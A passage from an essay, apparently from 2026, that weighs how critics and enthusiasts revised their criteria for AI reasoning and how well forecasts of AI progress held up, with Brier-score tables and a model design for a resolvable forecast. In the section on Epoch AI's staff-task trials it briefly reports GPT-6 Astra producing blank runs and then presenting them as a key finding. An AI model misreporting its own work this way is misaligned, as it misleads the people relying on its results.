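*Summits and Goalposts*, a 2026 essay, draws on the philosopher Imre Lakatos to suggest also checking whether a new criterion leads to a new test whose result could embarrass the person who proposed the criterion. The essay likens criteria that pass this check to the prediction of Neptune. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, calculated where that planet should be, and found Neptune. Ptolemy's followers, by contrast, kept adding circles to their Earth-centred model to fit observations they already had. The essay puts Chollet's successive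 ARC tests in the same category as the Neptune prediction.

### Marcus's questions

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is the critic most often accused of moving the goalposts. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020, he reported how GPT-2 completed unfinished sentences. Given a prompt describing four plates with one cookie on each, it put the total at 24. Given that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, it answered that A is bigger than B, which is true but only repeats the prompt.

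Marcus presented GPT-2 as a test of John Locke's idea that a mind can learn nearly everything from experience, and concluded that "so far it has failed". He counted GPT-2's wrong answers as evidence against the idea, so by the arithmetic above, right answers from a similar but larger system should have counted as evidence for it.

They came quickly. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* describes how one user asked GPT-3 the same kind of questions and found that it handled all of them. The user's prompt framed the exchange as a conversation with Stephen Hawking, who "answers your questions clearly and correctly". This framing is arguably fair, because a model that continues text has to infer what kind of text it is continuing, and without the framing it could be a story in which four cookies become 24.

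Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, then wrote new questions for GPT-3. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* explains that OpenAI wouldn't give them access, so an acquaintance ran the tests. Of 157 tests in August 2020, GPT-3 passed 71 and failed 70, and 16 answers were flawed. In one failed test, the prompt described a thirsty person drinking cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead."

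In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried 15 of the published failures on a newer version of GPT-3. He reported in *My Bet* that it got between five and seven of the nine GPT-2 questions right, and scored four and a half out of six on the GPT-3 ones. He described a cycle in which critics find a trivial task that a model fails, a bigger model does it, and the critics find a slightly less trivial one. He didn't think this proved Marcus wrong, because repairing one of the stupid habits of ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, wouldn't have made it intelligent.

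Davis and Marcus (2022) found a flaw in Alexander's method. He had retested only questions that earlier models got wrong, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, they reran 80 examples and found that the success rate had risen only from 45 to 50 per cent. The new version failed a sum about frogs on a log that the old one had got right. Even without any improvement, a model with an even chance of getting each question right would, about a third of the time, correctly answer at least four out of six questions it had previously failed.

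Their own comparison was also inconclusive. The difference of five percentage points is smaller than its standard error of about seven, so the results are consistent with anything from a slight decline to a large improvement. They also graded the answers themselves, and they were strict. GPT-3's answer for a diner with soup but no spoon was to ask the waiter for a spoon, or for a fork or a straw if there were no spoons. They marked it as a failure because it included the fork and the straw.

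GPT-4 made the dispute over these questions obsolete. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that GPT-4 answered all 15 correctly in 2023. By then the questions had been on the web for a while, so OpenAI might have trained on them. But GPT-4 did just as well on a couple of questions that the tester reworded. One commenter also pointed out that the published articles contained GPT-3's bad answers, so a model that copied them would have got the questions wrong.

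Marcus had answered the charge of moving the goalposts in advance. In June 2022, he wrote in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that the questions were only samples of six kinds of problem: biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, keeping track of objects and people, and non sequiturs. These categories came from his 2020 article with Davis, and he traced the underlying demands to their 2019 book, *Rebooting AI*. He had also complained about secret training data before GPT-4 existed, so his objection that nobody knew what GPT-4 had learned from was not new.

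Marcus was willing to bet that within a day of getting GPT-4, he and Davis would find "lots of examples of failures". He allowed that glaring errors might become rarer, but didn't say how rare they would have to be before he changed his mind. A determined examiner could find lots of failures in a person in a day too. Another commenter on the GPT-4 results suggested a better test, arguing that if a class of problems really stays hard for these models, someone should be able to build a benchmark that they keep failing. Marcus could have set a pass mark for each of his six classes of problems, using fresh questions and human scores for comparison.

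Marcus's later criteria are broader. In February 2026 Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, asked for robustness, reliable generalisation to new situations and autonomous pursuit of goals. Marcus had always criticised AI systems for lacking robustness. Autonomy wasn't on the 2020 list, but the three proposed it as a condition for general intelligence, which is a bigger claim than reasoning. They took it from older definitions, including one by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter from 2007. But Legg and Hutter's formal measure scores how well a system achieves the goals set by each environment, so the system doesn't need goals of its own.

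They also discounted AI solutions to Erdős problems because the systems had recombined existing techniques and some of the problems were merely obscure. Obscurity was a fair objection that February, but it doesn't apply to the unit distance problem, which an AI system solved in May. Their remaining objection is that the system finds proofs in the wrong way.

### Kambhampati and Mitchell

Subbarao Kambhampati's record is easier to assess because his group kept running the same test. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) found that models working alone produced a usable plan only about 3 per cent of the time on everyday tasks that people are generally good at. The group had introduced *PlanBench* (2022) to track progress, and GPT-4 failed most of its Blocksworld cases.

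When o1-preview solved nearly all of the main Blocksworld problem set in September 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues acknowledged a huge improvement and added conditions. The model solved 23.63 per cent of 110 larger problems. Given 100 problems that had been made impossible, it correctly identified 27 per cent as impossible and wrote a full, necessarily wrong, plan for 54 per cent. They also reported that 100 problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $1.80 with GPT-4, while a conventional planner solved them on a personal computer for almost nothing.

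Larger problems and impossible ones are fair extensions of a planning test, and the group had meant PlanBench to be extensible from the start. Its demand for guarantees wasn't new, since it had long favoured pairing language models with a program that checks their plans. The concern with cost was new. The researchers explained that earlier models spent no extra time on harder problems, whereas o1 could run up a large bill on them. A person who takes 40 seconds to work out how to stack five blocks has still planned, and o1's cost likewise has no bearing on whether it planned, though it matters to anyone choosing a planner.

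A change in the group's vocabulary is harder to defend. In 2024 the group regarded earlier models as approximate retrievers and contrasted o1 with them. Kempt and Lavie make the same distinction. They think "stochastic parrot", a 2021 metaphor for a system that strings words together by probability, may suit earlier models but not reasoning models. By 2026 the models had improved, but Kambhampati described them less generously, applying "approximate retrieval" to a reasoning model that had just solved a famous open problem.

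He did have new evidence, since his laboratory had meanwhile found that models could learn from meaningless steps. He also makes a testable prediction that models will stop succeeding as problems get longer. Corrêa and colleagues have reported some evidence against it. GPT-3.5 solved none of their large planning tasks, but they say the newest models' results overturn the earlier conclusion that language models can't plan reliably.

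Melanie Mitchell's group also added a condition after models matched people's accuracy on ConceptARC, asking whether the models had found the intended rule. But Mitchell had warned in 2021 that a benchmark doesn't necessarily test the skill it is named for. The new measure could also have helped the models as easily as hurt them, and it did help them on puzzles presented as images.

### Looser standards on the other side

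Enthusiasts have changed their criteria as well, usually by lowering them. In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, then at Microsoft, published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, about an early version of GPT-4. They started from a 1994 definition of intelligence that includes planning and learning from experience, then reported that GPT-4 was poor at planning and couldn't learn from experience in the ordinary sense. They still called it an early form of AGI. They admitted that their tests were subjective and informal. Outsiders couldn't rerun the tests on the same version of the model.

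"Sparks" has the same defect as Marcus's "lots of failures". A system of middling ability will produce plenty of both the impressive successes counted in the first and the embarrassing failures counted in the second, and neither standard includes a threshold for how many would be enough.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse others of weakening the definition of AGI by equating it with benchmark scores or economically useful work. OpenAI's charter already used an economic definition in 2018, before GPT-2, so that definition is older than they imply. News reports in 2024 described a bigger departure, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that tied AGI to profits. Højer and colleagues expected most of their respondents to be sceptical of such a definition because it leaves out generalisation and reasoning. A very profitable system could meet it despite reasoning badly, and a brilliant system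 could fail to meet it because it is expensive to run.

| Who | Earlier position | Later position | Had they stated the later condition before? | Could a result count against them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | January 2020, in The Gradient: GPT-2 has "no idea what it is talking about" | February 2026, in Quattrociocchi and colleagues: models "lack persistent goals" | Reliability, yes; goals, not in the 2020 list | Hardly, without an agreed error rate |
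| Kambhampati's group, on tests | *PlanBench*: "a useful marker of progress" | September 2024, in Valmeekam and colleagues: add "efficiency, cost, and guarantees" | Guarantees, yes; cost, no | Yes, and they published the measurements |
| Kambhampati, on process | September 2024: o1 seems to be "an approximate reasoner" | 2026: "approximate retrieval" | Yes, about older models | Yes, if success continues as problems grow |
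| Mitchell | 2021: a benchmark's name is no proof of what it tests | 2025: models must also state the rule | In general terms | Yes, and some results favoured the models |
| Bubeck | March 2023: GPT-4 is "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI | 2026: "the model is reasoning like a human would" | No | Not by any test he named |
| OpenAI | 2018: AGI beats people at "most economically valuable work" | 2024: a reported profit threshold | No | Yes, but profit doesn't measure reasoning |

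### Judging machines by human habits

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf described two mistakes in a 2024 paper on anthropocentric bias, the habit of treating human ways of thinking as the standard. One is to assume that a model lacks an ability because it failed a test, when something else may have caused the failure. Lost memory in the ARC games is an example. The other is to assume that a model doesn't really have an ability if it succeeds by an unfamiliar method.

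Anyone who moves from saying "it cannot" to saying "it does so in the wrong way" risks making that second mistake. Claude 3.5 Haiku got the right answer to 36 + 59 with a method that no school teaches. Denying that this is addition because people do it differently would be prejudice.

Caring about a model's method is reasonable rather than prejudiced when the method predicts mistakes. BERT's word matching was a bad method because it failed when the actor and the judge swapped places in a sentence. Millière and Rathkopf recommend combining behavioural tests with studies of a model's internal workings to find out what abilities the model has, without starting from a list of human ones. A critic who calls a method wrong should be able to name problems on which it will fail.

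### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level general intelligence. Their fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, says they rank the evidence in three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation, and in a Turing test in 2025 people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73 per cent of the time. The next is expert performance, such as Olympiad gold medals. They think current models have reached both of these tiers. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which they don't require because hardly any human would meet that standard.

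Their main argument is about fairness. We credit other people with intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and often on much weaker evidence than language models now provide. Intelligence can't require perfection, because people make mistakes and have false memories. Nor can it require a body that moves, since nobody doubted Stephen Hawking's intelligence.

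Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* collected replies, mostly from philosophers. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, yet call it anthropocentric to insist on tasks that involve a body. This is a good objection to their definition, but it has little bearing on whether AI systems reason.

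Tim Maudlin argues that intelligence can't consist only in behaviour. A big enough look-up table, with a stored reply to every possible message, could pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. He also thinks it reasonable to demand more of a machine than of a person, just as shoppers who can recognise fruit at a glance should look harder if they know that a lot of people have been making convincing fakes.

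The lookup table refutes a definition based purely on behaviour. It is a weaker objection to behavioural evidence, because nobody could build such a table. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens, and the visible universe has around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any system that passes the test in practice must therefore do something cleverer than look up the answer. Maudlin replies that language models are unintelligent and yet much smaller than the table, but this assumes that they are unintelligent, which is what he and Chen disagree about.

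Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the *Nature* argument to functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does. But a functionalist needn't accept that the look-up table has mental states. Most versions of the theory require internal states that play the right roles between input and output, and the table has none. Circuit studies would then be relevant evidence, and Chen and colleagues could cite the Dallas and Texas features to support their case.

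Vannacci (2026) rejected the comparison with people in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*. Scientists don't fully understand how the human mind produces behaviour, but they built language models and know that these work by predicting tokens. On this view, token prediction is enough to explain what the models do, so there is no need to suppose that they are also intelligent. Showing otherwise would require evidence of behaviour that token prediction can't fully explain.

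No machine could meet that condition, because everything a computer does follows from its mechanism, including checking a proof. No result could therefore count against the criterion. It would also oddly imply that once neuroscientists fully explained the brain, we would no longer need intelligence to explain human behaviour. Knowing that a model predicts tokens doesn't explain how it chooses the right one when that token depends on a long calculation.

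Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply with data, describing an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident verdicts even when the uncertainty was explicit in the input. This specific difference has practical consequences, and it is better evidence against human-like judgement than a look-up table that nobody can build. Yet the researchers found it by comparing what people and models did with the same material, which is the kind of evidence Chen and colleagues want everyone to use.

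## How good were the forecasts, and what should a forecast specify?

Critics and enthusiasts can both reinterpret a result after the fact. A forecast with a date and a probability makes that harder, and enough of these forecasts have now reached their dates to compare them with what happened. AI systems mostly passed particular tests earlier than forecasters expected, but some well-known predictions of general AI set dates that were too early.

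### The MATH forecasts

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt started a contest to forecast the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition-style problems from his research group. The best system at the time scored 6.9 per cent on it. The entrants used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The table gives their combined forecasts for 30 June 2022 and the results reported in Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

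| Benchmark | Skill | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The forecasters expected models to score above 50 per cent on MATH by 2025, which Steinhardt thought was too optimistic. Models reached that score three years early. At least one person had told Steinhardt's group that the dataset was pointless because its problems were so far beyond what machines could do.

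The forecasters gave whole probability distributions, and the MATH and MMLU results were both far out in the tails. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be, which may have hurt the MMLU forecasts but probably doesn't explain the error on MATH. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought it 90 per cent likely that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score using software without that limit. The group gave only about a 25 per cent chance that it would be above 50.3 per cent, the score actually reached four years earlier.

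The 50.3 per cent result came out on the day the question closed, which Steinhardt says was a coincidence. If it had come out a day later, the forecasters would have looked much better without understanding AI any better.

One commenter on Steinhardt's post offered a good explanation for the miss. In 2021 researchers had tried only a few models on MATH and hadn't yet made them write out their steps. When few researchers have tried a test, a low score is weak evidence that scores will stay low. The commenter cited LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score rose from 7.3 to 49 per cent within a year.

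Steinhardt's own forecasts, made in July 2022, were better. According to his *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the next year's MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he had slightly overestimated the MATH result and underestimated the MMLU result.

### A gold medal at 2.3 per cent

The largest scored set of forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included superforecasters, who have a record of accurate prediction, and experts in AI and other fields. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters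 had given this a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6 per cent.

A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score,

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and the worst possible one scores 1. For the Olympiad, the superforecasters score (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 and the experts 0.835. The table also treats three benchmark results as yes-or-no events, using the probability that each group gave to what happened. QuALITY is a test of reading long passages.

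| Result | Superforecasters | Brier score | Experts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 0.955 | 8.6% | 0.835 |
| MATH | 9.3% | 0.823 | 21.4% | 0.618 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 0.861 | 25.0% | 0.563 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 0.638 | 43.5% | 0.319 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.819 | 24.6% | 0.584 |

Answering 50 per cent to every question would have scored 0.25, better than both groups. But the same strategy would do badly on a longer list of surprising events, because most of them don't happen.

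For the same reason, the Olympiad alone can't rank the two groups. Suppose they had given 2.3 and 8.6 per cent to 20 unrelated events of this sort, and only one had happened. Their average Brier scores would be almost the same, at 0.048 for the superforecasters and 0.049 for the experts. The experts' forecast would score better in the long run if such events happened more than 5.45 per cent of the time, which is the midpoint between the two forecasts, but one Olympiad can't show how often they happen. The result does favour the experts somewhat, because they gave it 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did.

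These four results are better evidence than one would be, but they aren't independent. A general improvement in language models would raise all four, so a forecaster who underestimated that improvement would underestimate all four. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons.

The forecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, depending on the group, but it cost $7.50, so they weren't uniformly pessimistic about technology. The typical individual in either group was no more accurate than two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but still didn't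 beat extending the trend.

### Two people and one bit

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, had disagreed about the same gold medal in November 2021. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that he put the chance of an AI gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 at 8 per cent, while Yudkowsky put it above 16 per cent. If Yudkowsky's figure is taken as exactly 16 per cent, the Brier scores are 0.846 for Christiano and 0.706 for Yudkowsky, where lower is better. Yudkowsky won, but his forecast didn't necessarily mean he expected a gold either.

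Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed in advance on how much credit each outcome would earn. Yudkowsky had given an AI a 16% chance of winning gold and Christiano had given it 8%, so a gold would earn Yudkowsky log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 "bit of epistemic credit". If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. Someone who gives an unlikely event a somewhat higher chance than others do gains much more if it happens than they lose if it doesn't. Christiano added that neither of them had thought about the question very carefully, so it would also be reasonable not to update much.

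Christiano's more specific forecast held up. He gave a 4 per cent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem at one of those Olympiads, and the gold-level systems of 2025 all failed problem 6, which is usually the hardest. He had expected gold to be easier for a machine than the hardest problem, because the difficulty of the other problems varies from year to year. One commenter, who had been on the jury of a similar contest, worked through the 2015 paper and found two geometry problems that a program could solve mechanically and three others that were also fairly approachable. A specialised program might have scored 35 points that year while falling far short of the ability needed for the sixth problem.

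This disagreement was carefully worded, but its deadline was still ambiguous. Christiano later explained, in a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that people were confused about whether the deadline was the 2025 Olympiad or the end of 2025. Both phrases had appeared in the original exchange. The stricter definition they had borrowed required developers to publish the system's code before the contest, a condition Yudkowsky rejected as an obstacle unrelated to ability. Christiano eventually confirmed that the market should resolve in favour of a gold.

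### Betting on general AI

In June 2022, Wadhwa and Marcus challenged Musk over the future of AI in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Two years later, Musk guessed that AI "smarter than any one human" would probably arrive around the end of 2025. In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus writes that he publicly disagreed and that an investor then offered to raise the stake to $10 million. The end of 2025 passed without such a system, on any ordinary reading of Musk's words. But his wording is loose enough to dispute, since by then models had outscored nearly everyone on some hard exams.

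Bets that list their conditions are easier to judge. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2022) offered even odds that no more than one of seven things would happen before 2026. Four were high scores on MMLU, MATH and a programming test, and an Olympiad gold. The other three were an enormous training run, a robot that could wash dishes and put them away at close to human speed, and a Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* at one point gave them an 8 per cent chance of winning. The way they combined the items mattered as much as the items themselves, because two exam results were enough to lose them the bet even if the robot condition was never met.

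*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a bet that Marcus made on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Its terms are among the best of any public bet on general AI. Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. He put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, which at face value makes sense only if he was more than 91 per cent confident. But both have promised their stakes to charity whoever wins, so they are mainly risking their reputations. Soon after the announcement, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning.

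Six of the tasks are at the level of ordinary adults or experts, such as following the plot of a new film, learning an unfamiliar video game, or writing legal briefs without inventing cases. If AI can do all six, Brundage still needs two of the other four: a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay, a Nobel-calibre discovery, and the conversion of ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The proofs look like his best chance after the formalisations of 2026, but he would also need the book, the screenplay or the discovery, and few people ever produce work at that level.

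### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

Forecasting test scores seems to have become easier. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, reviewed an earlier tournament on AI progress and found that the crowd on Metaculus had only narrowly beaten chance. Most of those questions closed before or soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasts of 2025 scores in a survey did much better. The median forecast was about right for RE-Bench (tasks in AI research) and FrontierMath, and fairly close for OSWorld (using a desktop computer) and SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults).

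The exception was Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents explained their answers by saying that the exercises were hard and did not look at how fast scores were rising, though that trend would have helped them. Extending a trend would not have helped much with MATH in 2021 or with the Olympiad because, as Christiano noted at the time, there was hardly any trend to extend. The 2025 forecasts may therefore have been good partly because each test they covered already had a history of scores.

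The blog Planned Obsolescence forecast whole tasks. In January 2026 its author gave AI about an 80 per cent chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20 per cent chance of doing each of five harder ones. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports how these forecasts stood on 13 August.

| Area | About 80% likely | In August | About 20% likely | In August |
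|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not met |
| Game design | Make a visual novel as good as the trashiest that sell | Probably met | Make a game as good as a named favourite | Not met |
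| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

If the probabilities were right, about five of the ten should come true by December (five times 0.8 plus five times 0.2). By August, with more than four months to go, three had at least probably come true and two were debatable. The author judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 per cent faster than expected, but ten forecasts are too few to confirm such a precise figure. The unevenness of the progress stands out more. Several AI systems got full marks at the Olympiad, but nobody could point to a birthday party that one had organised from start to finish. Such gaps can close quickly. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with Slay the Spire to winning more than 90 per cent of runs at its lowest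 difficulty.

### When the test falls and the job remains

People forecast test scores because they expect the scores to reflect more than performance on the test. To check whether they do, researchers at Epoch AI tried to get models to do the researchers' own jobs. Anson Ho made the first attempt in February 2026. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, he proposed picking tasks that people do regularly, seeing how well AI does them, and repeating the exercise as models improve. The models failed all of his tasks, but he didn't expect them to keep failing until the end of the decade.

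By October this had grown into a trial of six models on 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) held the work to the standard they expect of a colleague. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65 per cent of the items on the grading sheets. All of the work would still have been sent back for revision if a person had handed it in.

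A score of 65 per cent also doesn't mean that the models were two-thirds of the way to doing the job, because they may have met the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of answers that 22 per cent of runs returned nothing. It then presented the blanks as a key finding about the models it was testing. This mistake would ruin a study even if most of the steps had been finished.

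Epoch AI repeated the trial in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Even a perfect forecast of the index would not have revealed that gap.

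The trial has its own biases. It covers one small organisation, whose staff decided what counts as good enough. In October the researchers dropped a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. Removing tasks as models master them keeps the average down, so it is a poor measure of progress even if it fairly describes the remaining tasks.

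AI systems' scores on other tests of paid work vary widely, but all are lower than their exam scores. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI system completes a freelance project, such as an architectural drawing or an animation, at least as well as a paid professional did. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate rose from 2.5 per cent at the test's release to 15.8 per cent with Claude Fable 5. The same model led on a set of 91 office tasks but fully solved only 3 per cent, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Stronger models tended to meet the obvious requirements but miss details that could be found only by combining several documents. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to devise a training technique as good as one in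 a recent paper that the models hadn't seen. The best attempts achieved 15 per cent of that technique's gains.

These results make it hard to say whether forecasts of general AI were wrong by a little or a lot. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, and Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman said AGI had arrived. Two months later, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defined AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He called Anthropic's newest model "almost" there but found it well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Brockman and Mollick could therefore reach opposite verdicts on a forecast of "AGI by 2026" even if they agreed about every score.

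### Rewriting "AI will truly reason by 2028"

A forecast like this can't be proved wrong, because it doesn't specify which AI it covers, what "truly" excludes, or whether "by 2028" means the start or end of that year. A resolvable version has to specify at least eight things. The terms below are invented, and a critic might prefer others, but anyone could tell whether a system had met them.

| Item | Example terms |
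|---|---|
| Task set | 1,000 problems in planning, logic and everyday inference, each in a familiar and an altered version |
| Secrecy | People write the problems after the model's release, and nobody at an AI company sees them before the test |
| Harness | Software that the developer offers to all customers, with nothing built for this test and no internet access |
| Budget | $20 and one hour for each version of a problem |
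| Attempts | One answer to each, and one entry per developer per year |
| Human baseline | 500 paid graduates, each solving 20 problems in the same time, with no one seeing two versions of the same problem |
| Grader | A program wherever one can check the answer, and otherwise two experts who don't know whether a person or a machine wrote it, with a third to settle disagreements |
| Deadline | The end of 31 December 2028, for a model on sale to the public by then |

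The question could then be whether an AI system will both match or beat the average human score on the altered problems and drop at most five percentage points more than people do when the problems change. Comparing the two drops matters because some changes make a problem harder for everybody.

The task set has to be large because a model's scores on the two versions will differ by chance, even if its true accuracy is 80 per cent on both. If the answers are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / n), where n is the number of problems. That is 5.7 points with 100 problems, which would make a five-point limit nearly meaningless, and 1.8 points with 1,000. The human average needs enough answers too, which is why the example includes 10,000 paid answers.

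The number of attempts can change the outcome just as much. A model with a 30 per cent chance of passing on any one run has an 83 per cent chance of passing at least once in five independent runs. A question about whether "any AI" will pass has the same problem. Each extra entrant adds another chance of a pass, so the forecaster needs to know how many entrants there will be.

A forecast question has to specify the harness because, as the ARC results showed, one model's score can range from 63 to almost 100 per cent depending on what it is allowed to remember. The question needs a spending limit for similar reasons, but the limit doesn't have to be low. Marcus and Brundage allow about $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of work for each task, since they want to know what is feasible rather than what is cheap.

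When no program can grade the work, Epoch AI recommends using people who already judge such work for a living. At the 2025 Olympiad, official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students'. A law review or a short-story contest could judge AI submissions in a similar way. Using AI models to grade AI milestones is risky. When Planned Obsolescence asked two models to help score its forecasts, Claude Fable answered that an AI had probably organised a birthday party without anyone documenting it, and GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed.

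The party shows that a question also needs to specify what happens if nobody runs the test. Marcus and Brundage let their judges decide that a task is feasible even if no company has bothered to do it. A simpler solution is to set the money aside in advance and cancel the question if the test doesn't take place.

### Forecasting the inference separately

If a model passes the test, people who predicted this will want credit for being right about reasoning, and sceptics will answer that the test didn't measure reasoning after all. Michael Vassar raised this problem with the other party to the bet in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, asking how winning such a bet could change people's minds.

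Asking a second question at the same time as the first makes forecasters commit to what the test result would show about wider ability. For example, they could be asked how likely the same system is to complete, within six months, at least eight of ten new staff tasks at an organisation like Epoch AI, to the standard that organisation expects of its employees. They would give one probability for the case where the system passes the test and another for the case where it fails. Someone who gives the same probability for both is saying in advance that the test has no bearing on wider ability, and can't later treat a failure as proof that the ability is missing.

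Separating the questions also exposes disagreements that a single number hides. Imagine that Ana gives a 90 per cent chance that a model will pass the test and a 20 per cent chance that a model that passes can do the staff work. Ben gives 30 and 60 per cent. Both therefore give an 18 per cent chance that a model will pass and also be able to do the work, but Ben thinks the test is harder than Ana does and that a pass is stronger evidence that a model can do the work. If a model passed, Ben's 18 per cent would rise to 60, while Ana's would rise only to 20.

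Some consequences are too distant to check within a few years, but forecasters can still say in advance how nearer results would change their estimates. Christiano did this for the Olympiad, writing that a gold for an AI might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, which doubles the odds. Since he gave gold an 8 per cent chance, to be consistent he had to lower his probability slightly if no AI won gold, to about 23.7 per cent, because 0.08 × 40 + 0.92 × 23.7 = 25. He also said he would update less if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened. Marcus and Brundage agreed beforehand that completing eight of their ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality, so whoever loses will find it hard to dismiss the result.

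Choosing good pairs takes work. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about how dangerous AI is. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group at 0.12 per cent. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their beliefs the most. The same exercise would suit a dispute about reasoning. It would probably rule out most benchmarks, since few people on either side would change their minds because of another benchmark result.

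Someone who defines reasoning by the process behind an answer would want to replace the second question with one about interventions inside the network, like the swap of Texas for California, because staff work can't show how a model reaches its answers.

### What precise questions leave out

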